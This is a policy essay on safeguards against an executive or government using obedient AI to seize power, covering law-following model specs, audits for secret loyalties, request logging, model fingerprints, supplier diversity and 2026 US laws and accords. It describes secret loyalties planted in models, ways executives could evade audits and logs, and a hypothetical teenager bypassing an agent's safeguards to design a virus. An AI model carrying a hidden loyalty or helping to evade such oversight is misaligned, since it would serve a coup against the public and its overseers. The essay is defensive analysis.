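The economist Noah Smith made the case for the state in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, written about a week after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. He argues that a state can no longer make laws or protect anyone if a private militia can defeat it, which is why Americans may own a gun but not a nuclear bomb or a tank with a working cannon. Many people in the industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, so Smith thinks a company that insists on full control of it is in effect asking to own a nuclear weapon. He argues that if one company had obedient AI far beyond human ability, its chief executive would rule the world in practice, and if several did, their leaders would be warlords. Smith is a friend of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and dislikes the Trump administration's methods,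 but he thinks AI companies must either submit to the state or try to overthrow it. He quotes the analyst Ben Thompson, who points out that Amodei, unlike the president, was not elected.

Smith makes a convincing case about who should win a contest between a company and a state, but says little about what the state may do after winning. A state can also keep its monopoly on force while licensing and inspecting private owners, as it does with companies that handle explosives.

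Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, worries more about the state. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he accepted that private firms probably should not set policy for the military. But he thought the Pentagon should simply have cancelled Anthropic's contract rather than threaten to ruin the company, because the threat signaled to every investor that private property was safe only until the government wanted it.

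After joining OpenAI, Ball described a deeper worry, that rulers may soon no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or taxpayers. People might then keep voting without having any real say. Ball would follow the American founders, who tried to set powerful people and institutions against one another so that none could dominate. He does not want to spread power as thinly as possible, because a world in which anyone can easily harm millions is also badly balanced.

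Objecting to government coercion can also protect a company whose owner is preparing a coup, though, since that owner would appeal to property rights too. A balance of power between companies and the president does little to protect the public if the two sides reach an agreement. Ball offers principles more than a mechanism, and he admits that the principles conflict.

In a September 2026 CBS interview quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, Amodei was willing to give up the technology only to "the right combination of governments". He feared that one government could abuse it as easily as one company could, and suggested that elected governments might oversee it jointly. A president who wanted to use AI illegally would then need the agreement of foreign leaders whose careers did not depend on him.

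Amodei expects joint oversight to take years to set up, but he has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027. Obsolete concludes that he would keep the most influence over decisions in the meantime, and argues that a truly democratic process would start by asking the public whether to build such AI at all. Joint oversight would also be difficult to enforce, because most of the machines are in the United States. A US president could ignore a foreign veto unless the other governments controlled something the president needed, such as chipmaking equipment.

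Some people who worry about AI safety think that control by one person might turn out well. They argue that past rulers caused suffering mainly because they feared rivals, wanted scarce wealth or believed false reports. A Soviet regional party chief, for example, promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output later collapsed. On this view, a ruler with loyal, superhuman AI would have no rivals to fear, could learn the truth by asking, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Spreading such AI widely might be worse, because many people could use it to invent weapons and the most ruthless might strike first. Preventing that could require surveillance so thorough that it would concentrate power anyway.

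Nobody has ever held absolute and secure power, so there is no direct evidence of how it would change a person. Part of the same argument is that competing for power makes people worse, yet this ruler would have just won an extremely fierce competition. Someone who puts the chance of a monstrous ruler at only 1 to 10 per cent is still accepting that risk for everyone, and a mistake could be permanent because there would be no election to correct it. The warning about spreading AI that can invent weapons is stronger, and it counts against some of the proposed safeguards.

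### Training AI to obey the law first

One of Cotra's two proposed rules would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train a model differently. An outside body would have to check that companies complied.

Forethought recommends putting such rules in the model spec, a document describing how an AI should behave, which developers train it to follow. Robots that followed these rules would refuse to build drones for an attack on officials, which would block the private-army scenario. An AI doing research would likewise refuse to help with illegal hacking. But planting a secret loyalty in an AI may not be illegal, so the spec would have to forbid that separately.

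Someone also has to decide what the law means when it is unclear. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain hidden power. If it defers completely to a court or committee, that body could use it to stage a coup. Today a supreme court that declared itself the government would probably get no support from the army, but obedient machines might carry out its orders. If the AI relies on its own reading of the text, it may act on an unnoticed loophole. Forethought's most confident advice is to test models on a huge range of strange cases before anyone relies on them.

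A requirement to obey the law restrains a company leader more than a president whose compliant legislature can change the law. Forethought therefore suggests further limits for governments. Their AI should not serve a party's interests, and no single person should command enough military machines to stage a coup. More tentatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so human soldiers would have to respond to any uprising at home.

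A chief executive could have staff remove these rules by retraining the model, which technical staff do routinely in their research. To prevent this, a company can require several people to approve changes and put separate teams in charge of different stages of training. It can also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders with copies of the code can check that the model in use is the one the auditors tested. This check would not reveal a loyalty that the model already had when the company computed the fingerprint.

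### Audits, logs and separate suppliers

Audits for secret loyalties are meant to prevent scenarios like Kastner's, in which a government adopts AI that secretly serves a chief executive. Forethought wants auditors to see the model, its training data, the code that produced that data and the record of changes to that code. A chief executive could most easily thwart an audit by choosing the auditor and calling the most revealing files trade secrets. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought's second-best option is to have an internal team examine everything while outsiders see less, but that team would be working for the person under suspicion.

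Logs could expose a plot earlier. Kastner's chief executive plans in private with a model that refuses nothing. A company could record every request to such models, require several people to approve their use, or never train them. Reviewers would need to compare many requests with the user's official duties, because a single request can look innocent. Someone searching for a security flaw, for example, may want to repair it or exploit it. Forethought also suggests that the AI should alert outsiders if anyone asks it for help with a coup. A leader could demand an exemption from logging on security grounds, so it matters whether the rules already cover the most senior people.

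Logging could also make the state too powerful, because a government that could read everyone's conversations with AI could use them for surveillance. Ball wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many settings, but wants actions that endanger bystanders or their property to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. A logging rule that covered only a company's unrestricted internal models would expose how its leaders use them without recording what ordinary users say.

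Buying military AI from several companies limits how many weapons one disloyal supplier can corrupt. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all use the same company's AI to design their machines, since that AI could sabotage them all. It also recommends having many officers each control a small group of machines, and a remote off-switch that does not rely on the AI's judgement. These measures would also restrain a president, who would still have to persuade many officers. In wartime, however, he could argue that a single supplier and a single command would be faster, and officials who feared losing might agree.

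A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought still expects them to help, because many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Removing a safeguard may also alert people who can resist. Forethought gives contracts as an example of a safeguard that a government cannot remove alone, because changing the terms requires the supplier's agreement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic only partly supports this. The Pentagon could turn to suppliers that accepted its terms, so contract terms restrain a government only if every good supplier insists on them.

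### Sharing powerful AI without arming everyone

Cotra's other proposed rule would require a company to sell any model it uses internally. A chief executive could not then have exclusive access to a far better model for designing weapons or planning a coup, because governments, rivals and critics could buy the same one. She prefers her two rules to trying to keep several companies at the same level, which she thinks would be hard to arrange. A closer race would also leave the companies less time to make their AI safe.

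A company could obey the selling rule without giving up much power. It might charge a price few could pay, or sell a version that refused dangerous requests while its executives used one that didn't. It could also sell the model but keep most of the chips. A buyer who can afford to run a thousand copies has little protection against an owner who runs a hundred million. An inspector would therefore have to check that the model was for sale, and also compare the version sold with the one used inside the company and the computing power behind each.

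The rule could also put dangerous abilities on the market too soon. Noahpinion imagines an angry teenager who bypasses an AI agent's safeguards and has it design a deadly virus and order a sample from a laboratory. Anthropic delayed the wide release of Mythos so that defenders could repair software first. A strict version of Cotra's rule would forbid that delay unless Anthropic also stopped using the model internally.

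Forethought argues that the risk of a coup is very high if only one person can use a dangerous AI ability, but that giving everyone access would also give it to terrorists and hostile states. In its view, sharing the ability among several trusted organisations that monitor one another keeps both risks lower. Denying it to everyone is safe only if nobody can get round the ban, because anyone who did would be the only person with the ability.

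Forethought applies different rules to different abilities:

- Weapons design should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it.
- Hacking ability should go first to the people who protect critical systems.
- The ability to do AI research should be available to a company's staff and auditors, so that a few executives cannot plant a loyalty that nobody else is able to detect.
- AI that is good at strategy or politics should usually be public, because it is most dangerous when only one side has it.

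But the same model has many abilities, so a company would have to let buyers use its political skills while reliably blocking its weapons skills. As with Smith's teenager, people may find ways around such blocks. Sharing with a fixed group also requires someone to choose its members. Forethought suggests including several political parties, both the executive and the legislature, and trusted foreign governments. This would make it harder for a president to fill the group with allies.

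Nationalisation would weaken most of these safeguards. If one government project replaced the competing companies, no outside developer would understand its AI well enough to check it, and the army would depend on a single supplier. Forethought accepts that a single project could improve security and slow a reckless race. It recommends that legislators, courts and ideally allied countries oversee any such project, which is close to Amodei's idea.

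### The rules in December 2026

Lawmakers and companies designed most of the existing measures for accidents and misuse by outsiders.

| Measure | Timing | Who gets information | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors due by 31 December 2026, minimum controls by 31 January 2027 | Each company's own board | No |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The public and state officials | Yes |
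| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The public and state officials | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors | Yes |
| METR's staff at Anthropic | Since October 2026 | METR, and the public through its reports | No law requires it |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Since November 2026 | Four organisations, and the public through their reports | No law requires it |

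President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of directors receive the reports. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that each committee will aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

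The accord would do little to reveal a leader's plot. Its text, as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, focuses on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and on models that access systems "in unintended ways". That phrase would not cover a break-in that the chief executive ordered, because the access would be intended. The accord sets no common method for the audits, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. The value of the board committee depends on who controls the board. Musk's votes elect most of SpaceX's directors, while a trust without a financial stake elects most of Anthropic's.

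A federal task force is supposed to report on AI risks within 120 days. It may consider whether to require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Mandatory reporting would be more useful than the AI Responsibility Accord, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. In June he ordered a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A company could avoid this examination by never releasing its best model.

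The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. But it defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident. In that incident, a model must help to create a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A coup by AI that obeyed a chief executive might meet none of these conditions.

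The law also leaves another gap because it counts a model as "frontier" only if training took more than 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, so the law's duties for frontier models probably don't apply to them. The state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

SB 53 is more useful for its protection of whistleblowers. Companies may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Officers and directors receive regular reports on these concerns, but the developer need not show executives the accusations against them. Whistleblowers could expose a plot as long as humans still do the safety work. An engineer in another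 department who found a hidden loyalty in an AI model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The law would do more to expose a company leader than to stop him. Its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The law also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A leader allied with a president could try to use both exceptions.

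New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53 but sets a shorter reporting deadline. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline helps mainly with accidents, because a leader who was planning a coup would not report it.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Audits could reveal a leader's plans if the auditors checked for hidden loyalties and unrestricted internal models. The audits begin in 2028, which would be too late in Kastner's story, where the secret loyalty is in place before the end of 2027.

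METR, an evaluation group, has the best chance of noticing a plot at Anthropic. Six of its employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. An executive who hid his use of AI from the company's own risk teams might hide it from METR too. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR depends on Anthropic for its access.

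OpenAI announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work as embedded assessors, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Their ability to expose a plot by an executive depends on whether that scope includes what executives do with internal models. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies also choose their evaluators. Assessors who found evidence of a plot could warn the public or the police, but they could not themselves stop the company's computers.
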